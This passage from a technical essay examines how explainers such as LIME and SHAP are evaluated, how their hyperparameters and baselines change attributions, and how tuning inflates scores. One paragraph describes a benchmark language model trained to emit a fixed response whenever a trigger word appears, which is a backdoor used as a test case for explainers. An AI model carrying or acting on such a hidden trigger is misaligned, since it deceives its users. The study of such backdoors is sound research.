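Explaining a transparent model avoids this gap, because the answer comes from the model itself. Logistic regression is the usual choice. It predicts a probability p through the log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the features:

log[p/(1 − p)] = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

Some studies, including the one that introduced OpenXAI, use the weights w as the correct attribution, although the weights are a global explanation. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, instead use the additive scores wᵢxᵢ, the amount each feature adds to the log-odds for a given input. They derive similar scores for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. Each feature's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its value's probability in one class to its probability in the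 other.

Suppose a lender's model gives the log-odds of repayment as 0.3 + 2 × savings − 0.5 × missed payments, with savings in units of $10,000. An applicant with $1,000 in savings and four missed payments has log-odds of 0.3 + 0.2 − 2 = −1.5, or an 18% probability of repaying. The average applicant has $10,000 in savings and one missed payment. The table shows three possible answer keys.

| Answer key | Savings | Missed payments |
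|---|---|---|
| Weights, w | 2 | −0.5 |
| Additive scores, w·x | 0.2 | −2.0 |
| Difference from average, w·(x − average) | −1.8 | −1.5 |

The weights make savings four times as important as missed payments, but in the additive scores for this applicant, missed payments are ten times as important as savings. The last row gives the exact SHAP values when the background is the full set of applicants. Savings come first again there, but they count against the applicant. An evaluator who scored these values against w·x would mark the sign for savings as wrong, even though the SHAP values are correct.

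Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend w·x as the only decomposition that the model uses to produce the log-odds. But w·x depends on where a feature's scale has its zero. Suppose a model adds 2 to the log-odds for each degree Celsius, so that a temperature of 20°C contributes 40. If we rewrite the model in Fahrenheit, the weight becomes 1.11, the temperature becomes 68 and the contribution becomes about 76. The intercept absorbs the difference, so every prediction stays the same. If we instead measure the contribution relative to an average temperature of 15°C (59°F), it is 10 on both scales. So w·x correctly describes how the model's sum adds up, but it is not the only correct explanation of the model.

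### What counts as close to the truth

Even when evaluators agree on the correct attribution, they have to choose how to measure an explanation's distance from it. Suppose the correct attribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and two explainers return A = (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) and B = (0.50, 0.22, 0.28).

| Measure | Better | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | higher | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Euclidean distance | lower | 0.18 | 0.11 | B |
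| Cosine similarity | higher | 0.956 | 0.983 | B |

Rank correlation compares only the order of the features, which A gets right, while B swaps the second and third. Euclidean distance adds up the squared errors and takes the square root, so it penalises A for understating the first feature by 0.14. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size.

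The right measure depends on how people will use the explanation. If a lender has to give an applicant the top two reasons for a decision, A gives the right reasons, while B gets the second one wrong. An engineer who wants to know how much the first feature contributed to the output would do better with B, which has that number exactly right.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation because people usually see explanations as ranked lists. They acknowledge that it can be misleading when a dataset has many unimportant features, since the order of those features is close to random. They also take absolute values before ranking, so an explainer that reversed every sign would get a perfect score.

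### How LIME and SHAP score

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) on 20 tabular datasets. LPI replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. For logistic regression, the mean rank correlation with the additive scores was 0.50 for LIME, 0.40 for KernelSHAP and 0.55 for LPI. On one insurance dataset, KernelSHAP's correlation was −0.30. LIME ranked first when they used cosine or Euclidean similarity instead of rank correlation.

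They were surprised that LPI did best and could not explain it. For a weighted sum, LPI comes to wᵢ(averageᵢ − xᵢ) and the exact SHAP value to wᵢ(xᵢ − averageᵢ). These differ only in sign, and the comparison ignored signs, so the two explainers would have tied if both had used the same rows and computed their values exactly. The gap between 0.40 and 0.55 must therefore come from how the experiment ran them, such as the choice of background rows or KernelSHAP's approximation, and it is weak evidence about which idea is better.

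Whether LIME or SHAP scored higher also depended on how the features were scaled. With standardised features, LIME's correlation was 0.50 and SHAP's was 0.40. When the researchers rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, LIME's correlation fell to 0.15 and SHAP's stayed at 0.40, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that explainers make hidden assumptions about how features are distributed. Another likely cause is that rescaling moved each feature's zero, which changes w·x and therefore the known answers.

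Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate parts, each depending on one feature or a small group of features. They took the value of each part as the known answer. Before scoring the explanations, they converted them to quantities comparable with these values. They converted LIME's coefficients back to the original scale and multiplied them by the feature values. They added each feature's true average contribution to its SHAP value, since SHAP measures differences from the average. If a part depended on two features together, they compared its value with the sum of the two features' attributions.

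The table gives some of their results as cosine distances. A cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 is perfect. A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of smooth curves.

| Dataset and model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.709 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 |
| FICO home-equity credit, GAM | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| FICO home-equity credit, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 |
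| MNIST handwritten digits, image network | 0.049 | 0.253 |

SHAP easily outperforms the other explainers here, but the conversion gives it an advantage. After the same conversion, an explainer that returned zero for every feature would give the true average contributions, which may already be close to the correct answer for a typical input. Carmichael and Scheirer could have measured this advantage by also scoring an all-zero explainer.

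Ragodos and colleagues found the opposite order when they scored both explainers against the coefficients of their loan formula. SHAP did worse than LIME at getting signs right, ranking features and picking out the most important ones. Coefficients are slopes, which LIME estimates when its binning is off, as it was in their experiments. Carmichael and Scheirer instead scored the explainers against contributions, which SHAP estimates. This difference in the known answers could explain most of the disagreement over which explainer is more accurate.

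### Networks built by hand

XAI-Units, a 2025 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, borrows the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where a programmer checks one small behaviour at a time. They set the networks' weights by hand, rather than training them, so that each network follows a known rule. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, some features cancel the effect of others, just as a normal temperature is no longer reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. They work out the correct attributions by replacing features with a baseline value, usually zero, and calculating the effect on the output.

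The table gives the mean squared error on four of the hand-built networks. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding the features in many random orders.

| Behaviour | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Conflicting features | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.175 |
| Interacting features | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
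| Logical AND | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the errors of LIME and KernelSHAP to their linear surrogates, which cannot fit a nonlinear model. That explanation is reasonable for LIME, but KernelSHAP's regression returns the exact Shapley values of any model, even a nonlinear one, when it is fitted on every subset of features. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values if they use the same baseline, so the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 is probably sampling error. The network with conflicting features has 20 inputs and therefore more than a million subsets.

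The small errors of Shapley sampling are also ambiguous. If features interact, replacing them one at a time gives a different answer from the Shapley value. For x₁ + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), one-at-a-time replacement gives (2, 1) and the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5), so even exact Shapley values would have a mean squared error of 0.25 when scored against the replacement answer. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out more generally that no single additive explanation fully describes a model with non-additive parts, so an evaluator who wants a single set of correct answers has to choose one.

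The benchmark also includes a language model with one billion parameters, trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. A good explanation should attribute that response entirely to the trigger word. In a version trained to follow the rule very reliably, the trigger's share of the attribution was 1.00 for Feature Ablation, 0.67 for Shapley sampling, 0.37 for LIME and 0.14 for KernelSHAP. In a version that followed the rule less reliably, no explainer gave the trigger more than 0.08. The explainers may have become worse, or the other words may really have mattered more in that model, since training doesn't guarantee that a model relies only on the trigger.

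### When Shapley values are certain to be right

For one class of models, the accuracy of Shapley values does not have to be tested, because it follows from a proof. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, consider GAMs without interactions:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

A generalized additive model (GAM) sums one curve fᵢ per feature, and each curve can have any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the Shapley value of feature i is then fᵢ(xᵢ), with each curve shifted so that its average is zero. This holds for KernelSHAP, which draws missing features independently of the known ones, even if the features are correlated in the data. Under Lundberg and Lee's original definition, it holds only if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg also ran the ordinary KernelSHAP software on a trained GAM, and its values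 fell almost exactly on the model's curve.

Most models that people want to explain have interactions, meaning parts that depend on several features at once. Write f_ij for the part that depends on features i and j together, f_ijk for the part that depends on three, and so on. The Shapley value is then

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ f_ij + ⅓ Σ f_ijk + … + (1/d) f_1…d,

where each sum covers the groups that include feature i. The method splits every interaction equally among the features involved, which loses information. With a zero baseline, the models x₁ + x₁·x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ both return 2 at (1, 1), and both have Shapley values of (1.5, 0.5). But setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second. A feature can even get zero while taking part in several interactions, if their effects cancel. For x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), x₁ gets ½ − ½ = 0.

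Bordt and von Luxburg restore the lost information with n-Shapley values, which give separate numbers to groups of up to n features. These values exactly recover any GAM whose interactions involve at most n features, but the explanations can be long. With 20 features, an explanation with single features and pairs has 210 numbers, and one with every possible group has more than a million. Estimation also becomes difficult as n grows. In their simulations with up to a million samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect the presence of a seven-way interaction. With too few samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that did not exist.

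### Whether success carries over to complex models

At a 2023 workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, von Luxburg used this theorem to argue that guarantees exist mainly where explanations are least needed. Jessica, a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog, reported the argument. Anyone can understand a GAM without interactions by plotting its curves, so a proof that SHAP recovers those curves helps little. For a deep network with thousands of inputs, a SHAP value averages over a vast number of interactions, and no theorem shows that the average means anything useful. Von Luxburg compared this with clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Theorists wanted proofs that clustering algorithms work, but got them only under assumptions so strong that anyone could have seen the clusters by looking at the data.

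Lundberg and Lee wrote, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," and designed SHAP for models too complex for this. Testing an explainer on logistic regression therefore measures its performance on a task it was not made for. Carmichael and Scheirer's results suggest that the difference between simple and complex models matters. They tested explainers on 2,000 synthetic formulas, and every explainer's errors grew as they added features and interactions. They note that ordinary neural networks have more interactions than their formulas did.

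Interactions are an imperfect measure of how much a model needs explaining, though. Bordt and von Luxburg found very many in k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input based on the most similar training examples, but a person can understand such a prediction by looking at those examples. Von Luxburg's argument is strongest against using a few attribution numbers to explain a complex model, and weaker against other forms of explanation.

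Researchers who test explainers on simple models reply that failure is still informative. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues call their method a sanity check. They argue that an explainer that cannot handle a simple task is very unlikely to handle a hard one, so developers can reject it early. Carmichael and Scheirer make the same argument, as do Ragodos and colleagues. Failure should therefore count heavily against an explainer, even though passing is only weak evidence that it is correct.

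I think an explainer that fails an easy test will usually fail on realistic models too, but *XAI-Units* provides an exception. On the network with conflicting features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 when the researchers set the weights by hand, but only 0.060 when they trained a network for the same task. In the hand-built network, a conflict pushes the gradients of the hidden units to zero, so neither feature gets any credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is less likely in a trained network because it spreads the conflict over many units. Since an explainer can do worse on a hand-built network than on a trained one, evaluators need to find out why it failed before they assume that it will fail elsewhere.

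The most useful failure in the benchmark exposed a bug in an implementation of DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline. In one hand-built classifier, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should have given these features zero attribution, but its error was 62.9, while the other explainers had zero error. Lee and colleagues traced the fault to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong output. Fixing this reduced the error to zero. If the same bug had affected a complex model without known correct attributions, users would have had no particular reason to doubt the results.

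## How explanation hyperparameters change the answer, and what tuning them does

The DeepLIFT error came from a bug, but explainers that work as intended also give different answers when their settings change. Some settings affect only how precisely the explainer estimates a number. For example, drawing more subsets in KernelSHAP brings its estimate closer to a fixed Shapley value. Other settings, such as LIME's kernel width or the baseline, change which number the explainer estimates.

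### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose we want to explain the output of the model f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0. The curve falls as it passes through zero, reaches a low point of −2 at x = 1 and then climbs steeply to 18 at x = 3. It is symmetric about the origin, so it has a high point of 2 at x = −1 and drops to −18 at x = −3. A one-dimensional version of LIME without bins would draw points uniformly between −w and w, where w sets the size of the neighbourhood, then fit a straight line by least squares and report its slope.

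Because the points average zero, the slope is the mean of x·f(x) divided by the mean of x². The mean of x² is w²/3 and the mean of x⁴ is w⁴/5, so

slope = (w⁴/5 − w²) / (w²/3) = 0.6w² − 3.

The table also gives R², the share of the variation in f that the line accounts for.

| w | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.99 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 0.51 |
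| 4 | +6.6 | 0.71 |

At w = 1, the explainer's slope indicates that raising x lowers the output. At w = 3 the slope is the same size but has the opposite sign, and at w = √5 it is zero. With enough points, each setting gives the same slope on every run, so rerunning the explainer doesn't reveal that the answer depends on w. Each slope is correct for the best line over its own neighbourhood. At w = √5, the R² of 0 does at least show that the line explains none of the variation in the output there, so the zero slope doesn't mean the model ignores x.

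The slope also changes sign with normally distributed weights, which are closer to LIME's kernel than a uniform neighbourhood is. For weights with standard deviation s, the slope is 3s² − 3, so the sign changes at s = 1.

### Moving the baseline

Shapley values depend on a baseline, though not on a kernel width. For f = x₁ + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the zero baseline gives attributions of 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. If the baseline of x₁ stays at 0 but that of x₂ is b, switching x₂ from b to 1 changes nothing while x₁ is 0 and raises the output by 1 − b once x₁ is 1. Averaging over the two orders of switching the features gives x₂ a Shapley value of (1 − b)/2, and x₁ gets the rest of the total, (3 + b)/2.

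| Baseline of x₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The model and the input are the same in all three rows. Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 removes x₂ from the explanation, and moving it to 2 gives x₂ a negative attribution.

When the baseline is a set of background rows, the choice of rows also determines how local the explanation is. Amoukou and Brunel study models that switch between formulas. In a simple case, the output is x₁ when x₆ is zero or less and x₃ when x₆ is positive. For an input with x₆ = −1, the model uses only x₁. If the features are independent and x₆ is positive in half of the background rows, however, the Shapley value of x₃ is a quarter of the difference between x₃ and its average. This happens because some mixtures of input and background values have a positive x₆, so the model outputs x₃ for them. Amoukou and Brunel consider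 this a failure of Shapley values even when the software computes them exactly. A user could avoid it here by keeping only background rows where x₆ is zero or less, which would make the Shapley value of x₃ exactly zero. But the user would need to know about the switch in advance, and the explanation would compare the input with a different population.

### LIME's kernel width in theory

In the cubic example, the model's curvature caused the trouble. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed that the width can matter even when the model is a straight line, because of LIME's bins. They analysed a simplified version of tabular LIME with normally distributed data and weights based on the true distance from the input. For a linear model with slope a, their formula for a feature's coefficient amounts to

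coefficient = a × (weighted mean of the feature inside the input's bin − weighted mean outside it).

The kernel width ν changes both means. A narrow kernel centres the weighted points on the input, and a wide one centres them on the average of the data.

Suppose f(x) = 10x, the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input is x = 0.5. With four bins, the input falls in the bin between 0 and 0.67.

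| Width ν | Mean inside the bin | Mean outside the bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −1.9 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | +1.3 |
| very large | 0.32 | −0.11 | +4.3 |

The model's slope is 10 everywhere, but at the narrowest width in the table, LIME gives the feature a negative coefficient. This happens because the input is closer to the top of its bin than the bottom, so most nearby points outside the bin have higher values than the points inside it. The coefficient crosses zero when the weighted points are centred on the middle of the bin.

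Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel width, using the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with ten features. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features have slopes of the same size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature dropped out of the explanation. The first kept a clearly nonzero coefficient, so the kernel wasn't simply too narrow to work. They advise against reading much into the size of LIME's coefficients, and found no principled rule for choosing the width.

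The default code behaves better in this respect. Its weights depend only on shared bins, so for a linear model the width cancels out of the coefficient, as Garreau and von Luxburg found in their later analysis. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also reports that a larger width hardly changes the explanations of linear models. But the number of bins still matters. With five bins instead of four, an input near the centre of symmetric data has a coefficient of zero, because it falls in a middle bin where the means inside and outside the bin are equal. In the example above, an input of x = 0.1 would get a coefficient of 4.3 with four bins and 0 with five.

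For nonlinear models, the width matters in the default code too. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every coefficient zero. At such a narrow width, samples outside the input's own bins have almost no weight, so the regression has almost nothing to compare the input with. The regression also slightly penalizes large coefficients, and when the weights are tiny, this penalty dominates and shrinks every coefficient to zero.

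### Seven explainers on ImageNet

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much such choices matter. They applied seven explainers to 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The models were two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and two robust versions trained to ignore small malicious changes to the pixels. All four classified every photograph correctly. The researchers varied one setting at a time and compared the resulting maps. They also scored each map on insertion, deletion and localisation error, which measures how badly the map locates the main object.

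The table shows some of the results for the ordinary GoogLeNet. Similarity measures how alike the images look, with 1 meaning identical. The number after ± is the standard deviation of one photograph's scores as the setting changes, averaged over the photographs. Sliding Patch is Occlusion with a square patch. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blurred area that removes the prediction.

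| Setting varied | Similarity of maps | Insertion score | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.14 |
| Sliding Patch, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| Sliding Patch, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.41 ± 0.14 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.15 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.15 |

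Changing the patch size by even one pixel moved the localisation error by about a quarter of its average. On average across the table's settings and all three scores, explanations of the robust classifiers varied 2.4 times less than explanations of the ordinary ones, so part of the sensitivity comes from the classifier.

Bansal and colleagues also averaged the score over all the photographs for each value of a setting, as papers usually do when reporting scores, and measured how much these averages differed. By this measure, changing the number of patches into which LIME divides an image had 130.5 times as much effect on insertion scores as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect of the seed, and the number of optimisation steps had 74 times the effect.

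The seed has little effect on these averages because its effects on different photographs cancel out. LIME's insertion score for one photograph has a standard deviation of about 0.046 between seeds. If the errors are independent, the average over 1,735 photographs has a standard deviation of 0.046/√1,735, or about 0.001. The number of patches shifts many scores in the same direction, so its effect remains in the average. A paper could therefore report a very steady average for an explainer even though the map it gives a person for one photograph changes on every run.

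The effects of non-random settings can also partly cancel. The researchers placed a tennis ball on a black image and ran Sliding Patch with five patch sizes. When the ball was 84 pixels across, patches of up to 29 pixels hid too little of it to change the prediction, so the maps were blank. When the ball was 19 pixels across, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. An average over both ball sizes would not reveal that a patch size suited to the large ball is wrong for the small one.

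### Defaults and inspection by eye

The easiest way to choose a setting is to keep the default. A default fixed years earlier cannot have been chosen to make a new result look good, but it may not suit new data. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise fungal infection and missing husk in photographs of barley grains. The networks were about 96% accurate, but the explainer settings published for ordinary photographs did not work on the grain images. LIME, for example, gave different explanations of the same grain depending on how the software divided the image into patches.

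The usual alternative is to choose hyperparameters by eye, as Smilkov and colleagues did for SmoothGrad's noise level. This favours clean pictures, which can mislead. Bansal and colleagues found that as they averaged more noisy copies, SmoothGrad's maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 came to resemble the plain gradient maps of the robust version, with similarity rising by up to about 1.4 times. A viewer might conclude that the two classifiers work alike. SmoothGrad estimates an average slope around the image, so a smoother map isn't an error in itself. But the smoothness comes partly from the explainer, so it is weak evidence of whether the classifier is robust.

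A more systematic method is to change a setting gradually until the explanation stops changing. A catalogue of tests by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, credits Graziani and colleagues (2021) with using this method to choose settings. It works well for choosing the number of samples, where the explanation settles on a fixed target. It works less well for kernel width, because LIME's explanations can settle at both extremes. Without bins, the explanation approaches the gradient when the kernel is very narrow, while a very wide kernel weights every sample equally, so the explanation describes the model as a whole. These two explanations can have opposite signs.

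*Green LIME* (2025) says researchers still debate what width is reasonable, and Amoukou and Brunel (2026) say the width is difficult to tune, particularly with many features.

### OptiLIME's trade-off between fit and stability

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) automated the choice of kernel width in *OptiLIME*. They argued that narrowing the kernel improves the fit to the model but makes the coefficients less stable, because the regression then has less spread in its data. The user sets a minimum R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME looks for the widest kernel that reaches it. This should give the most stable explanation with an acceptable fit.

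OptiLIME searches for the width that maximises a score. The score is R² when R² is below the target and twice the target minus R² when it is above, so it peaks where R² equals the target. Each evaluation requires running LIME and gives a noisy result, so the search uses Bayesian optimisation, which tries some random widths first and then picks new ones based on the results so far. With 10 random widths and 30 further steps, explaining one prediction took about two minutes on a laptop.

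All of this assumes that R² falls steadily as the kernel widens. Visani and colleagues confirmed this pattern on a small artificial dataset, but in the cubic example R² falls to 0 at w = √5 and then rises towards 0.84. Two widths therefore match a target of 0.5, w ≈ 1.87, where the slope is −0.9, and w ≈ 2.98, where it is +2.3. The sign of the explanation would depend on which width the search found. A target of 0.9 avoids this problem because only w ≈ 1.47 matches. However, the slope there is −1.7, while the derivative at x = 0 is −3, so even a good fit does not guarantee a slope close to the derivative.

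OptiLIME also chooses a different width for each input, which makes explanations hard to compare. Visani and colleagues applied it to a model of the risk of death, using health records of 14,407 people. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The model may well respond more strongly to age among older people, but the explanation for the 49-year-old used a narrower kernel, so some of the difference could come from the width. Explaining both people at both widths would separate the two causes.

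### Optimising a correctness score

Users of an explainer can also search for the settings that score best on a test of correctness. In his master's thesis *Explaining the Explainer*, which shares its main title with Garreau and von Luxburg's paper, van der Spek (2023) set up such a search for RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP on images and text. He tried every combination on a grid of settings, scored the explanations with deletion tests and a measure of sensitivity to small input changes, and compared the best-ranked settings with the defaults. Any such search favors the tuned settings, because if the grid includes the default, the best-scoring setting must do at least as well on the same score, even if the settings differ only by luck.

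Tětková and colleagues argue that explanation hyperparameters cannot be tuned automatically, because no single measure captures how good an explanation is overall. A search can still optimize one chosen measure, but in their view a better score on it may not mean a better explanation.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, dispense with settings as the thing to search over and optimise the attributions themselves for insertion and deletion. Their explainer, Ra-NEM, is a second network that learns to produce attributions for a fixed image classifier. Training repeats these steps:

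1. The second network gives every pixel of a training image an attribution.
2. The procedure adds random noise to the attributions and picks a random number k.
3. It keeps the k pixels with the highest noisy attributions and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or random values.
4. The classifier processes the altered image, and the second network's weights change so as to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

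Picking k at random makes the training score an estimate of the area under the whole insertion curve. Keeping or dropping a pixel is an all-or-nothing choice that gives no gradient to follow, so the procedure uses a smooth substitute to calculate weight updates.

Møller and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others. Their main score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, where higher is better.

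| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |

Ra-NEM had the highest score of nine explainers on three of the four classifiers, but came fifth on VGG16, where RISE was best. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts an attribution in one step and, unlike RISE, doesn't query the classifier on altered copies of the new image.

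Møller and colleagues also found that Ra-NEM was, on average, the least sensitive to small changes in the input, and that its maps changed when they randomised the classifier's weights. On ResNet50, removing 17% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 24% in RISE's order. This removal test replaces pixels with zeros, as the training did, so it is close to the original criterion. The result supports Ra-NEM's ranking of pixels for that kind of removal but gives little evidence about other kinds. As Møller and colleagues point out, only the order of Ra-NEM's numbers is meaningful, so they cannot show how much a pixel contributed.

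### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the setting with the highest score makes that score a biased estimate, even if each score was unbiased beforehand. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true score of 0.60, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some settings will score above 0.60 and some below, and the search keeps the luckiest. The highest of 20 normal errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the expected best score is

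0.60 + 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.69.

| Equally good settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.73 |

On fresh data, the winner would score 0.60 on average, like all the others. If a rival explainer with a true score of 0.63 were run once with its default settings, the tuned explainer would usually appear better despite being worse.

Settings usually differ in quality, so tuning usually brings a real gain as well as an illusory one. If the true scores of the 20 settings vary normally around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the measurement error, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07, and the best one averages about 0.73. Half of the variance is error, so on average half of this 0.13 gain is luck, and the true score of the chosen setting is about 0.67, a real improvement of 0.07.

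Selection bias is worst in small studies with many settings. It is smaller when every setting explains the same inputs, because some inputs will be easy or hard for all of them, and that shared error does not affect which setting scores best. If the correlation between the settings' errors is 0.75, the bias halves and the expected best score is about 0.65. Using 100 times as many inputs reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, and the expected best score to 0.61.

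Published results rarely give enough detail to calculate the bias, but they sometimes contain clues. Møller and colleagues report a score of 0.607 for Ra-NEM on ResNet50. They separately report five identical training runs, which all scored lower, from 0.581 to 0.602, with an average of 0.591. The first of six equivalent runs has a one-in-six chance of scoring highest, so this is no sign that they picked the first run for its score. They also used six values of k per image in training, although eight scored higher, at 0.617. The average of the reruns is still the better estimate of what a new user would get, and it is above RISE's 0.568.

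The same bias arises outside explainers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) train image classifiers to use the intended part of a picture. They chose the strength of that training by measuring accuracy on the same test images for which they report the improvement.

### When tuning is legitimate

Tuning is least controversial for settings that control only precision. A user can increase the number of subsets KernelSHAP samples until the standard error is small enough. This doesn't require a measure of explanation quality, because the number of subsets doesn't change the values being estimated.

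Before choosing a width, baseline or patch size, the user has to decide what the explanation should describe, and should write down the criterion for the choice before seeing any results. A lender might compare each rejected applicant with the average approved applicant, since this matches the question applicants ask. That settles the baseline without a search. If several settings remain reasonable, the user can search among them, but trying several criteria and reporting the one with the best result only moves the selection bias from the settings to the criterion.

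The reported score should come from data that played no part in choosing the setting. When one setting serves a whole dataset, this means new inputs. When the setting is tuned separately for each input, as in OptiLIME, the score for that input needs at least new random perturbations. Scoring on new data removes the 0.09 gained by luck in the example with 20 equal settings. A comparison between explainers also requires giving each the same opportunity for tuning.

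A tuned explainer should be checked with a second test that rests on different assumptions, because fresh data alone don't reveal whether it has adapted to the peculiarities of the first. With Sliding Patch there may be no random error, since the explainer and the insertion test give the same result every time. Choosing the best of the five patch sizes for each photograph would still raise GoogLeNet's average insertion score by at least 0.06, because the highest of five differing numbers must be above their average. The gain is real for that test on those photographs, but part of it may come from how the classifier reacts to half-finished images. For an explainer tuned on insertion, a model with known attributions would be a stronger check than deletion with the same replacement values.

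Reporting every trial lets readers judge how much the choice of settings matters. If 18 of 20 settings give the same top feature, the choice hardly matters to someone who needs only that feature. If the feature's sign changes halfway through the range of settings, as in the cubic example, the full set of answers is more informative than any single one. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only that the settings were tuned.

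Testing on new data corrects the gap between a measured score and its long-run average, but it doesn't help if the criterion measures something other than what the user wants to know. In a similar case, Dembinsky and colleagues found that training made their models' attributions match the outlines of objects better, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but didn't reliably make them more faithful to the model.

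More data can even make matters worse, as the cubic model shows. Suppose an engineer wants to know how the output changes when x rises from 0 to 3, and chooses the width with the highest R² on fresh points. The narrowest width always scores highest, and its slope of about −3 predicts that the output will fall by 9, but it actually rises by 18. A million more points would only make the engineer more confident in the narrow width. Querying the model for f(0) and f(3) would have answered the question without any tuning.

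## How the test or the model can be chosen to favour an explanation

An explainer can score best in a comparison without any change to its own settings, because whoever runs the comparison also chooses the evaluation hyperparameters and the model to explain. There are usually several reasonable options for both. Trying them all and reporting the most favourable result creates the same selection bias as tuning the explainer.

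### Choosing the settings of a removal test

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared three explainers on MNIST's handwritten digits: KernelSHAP, Saliency (a gradient method) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They scored the explainers with a deletion test, where a lower score is better.

| Replacement for removed pixels | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
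|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blurring | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

Saliency ranks first and LRP last when the test replaces parts of the input with noise, but LRP ranks first when the test blurs them instead. Both replacements are common, so researchers could report either result without raising suspicion.

The digits' black background is a likely reason for the reversal. Noise lights up background pixels, while blurring leaves most of them black. The gradient can be large at a black pixel, but basic LRP assigns that pixel a relevance of zero. A noise test therefore favours Saliency for information about the background that a blurring test hardly uses.

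Wickstrøm and colleagues describe the search for a favourable test as two optimisation problems. Let F(e, a) be the score of explanation e under settings a, with the sign arranged so that higher is better, and let A be the set of settings that other researchers would accept. Someone who wants to improve one explainer's score solves

intra-manipulation: choose a in A to maximise F(e, a).

Someone who wants that explainer to beat its rivals solves

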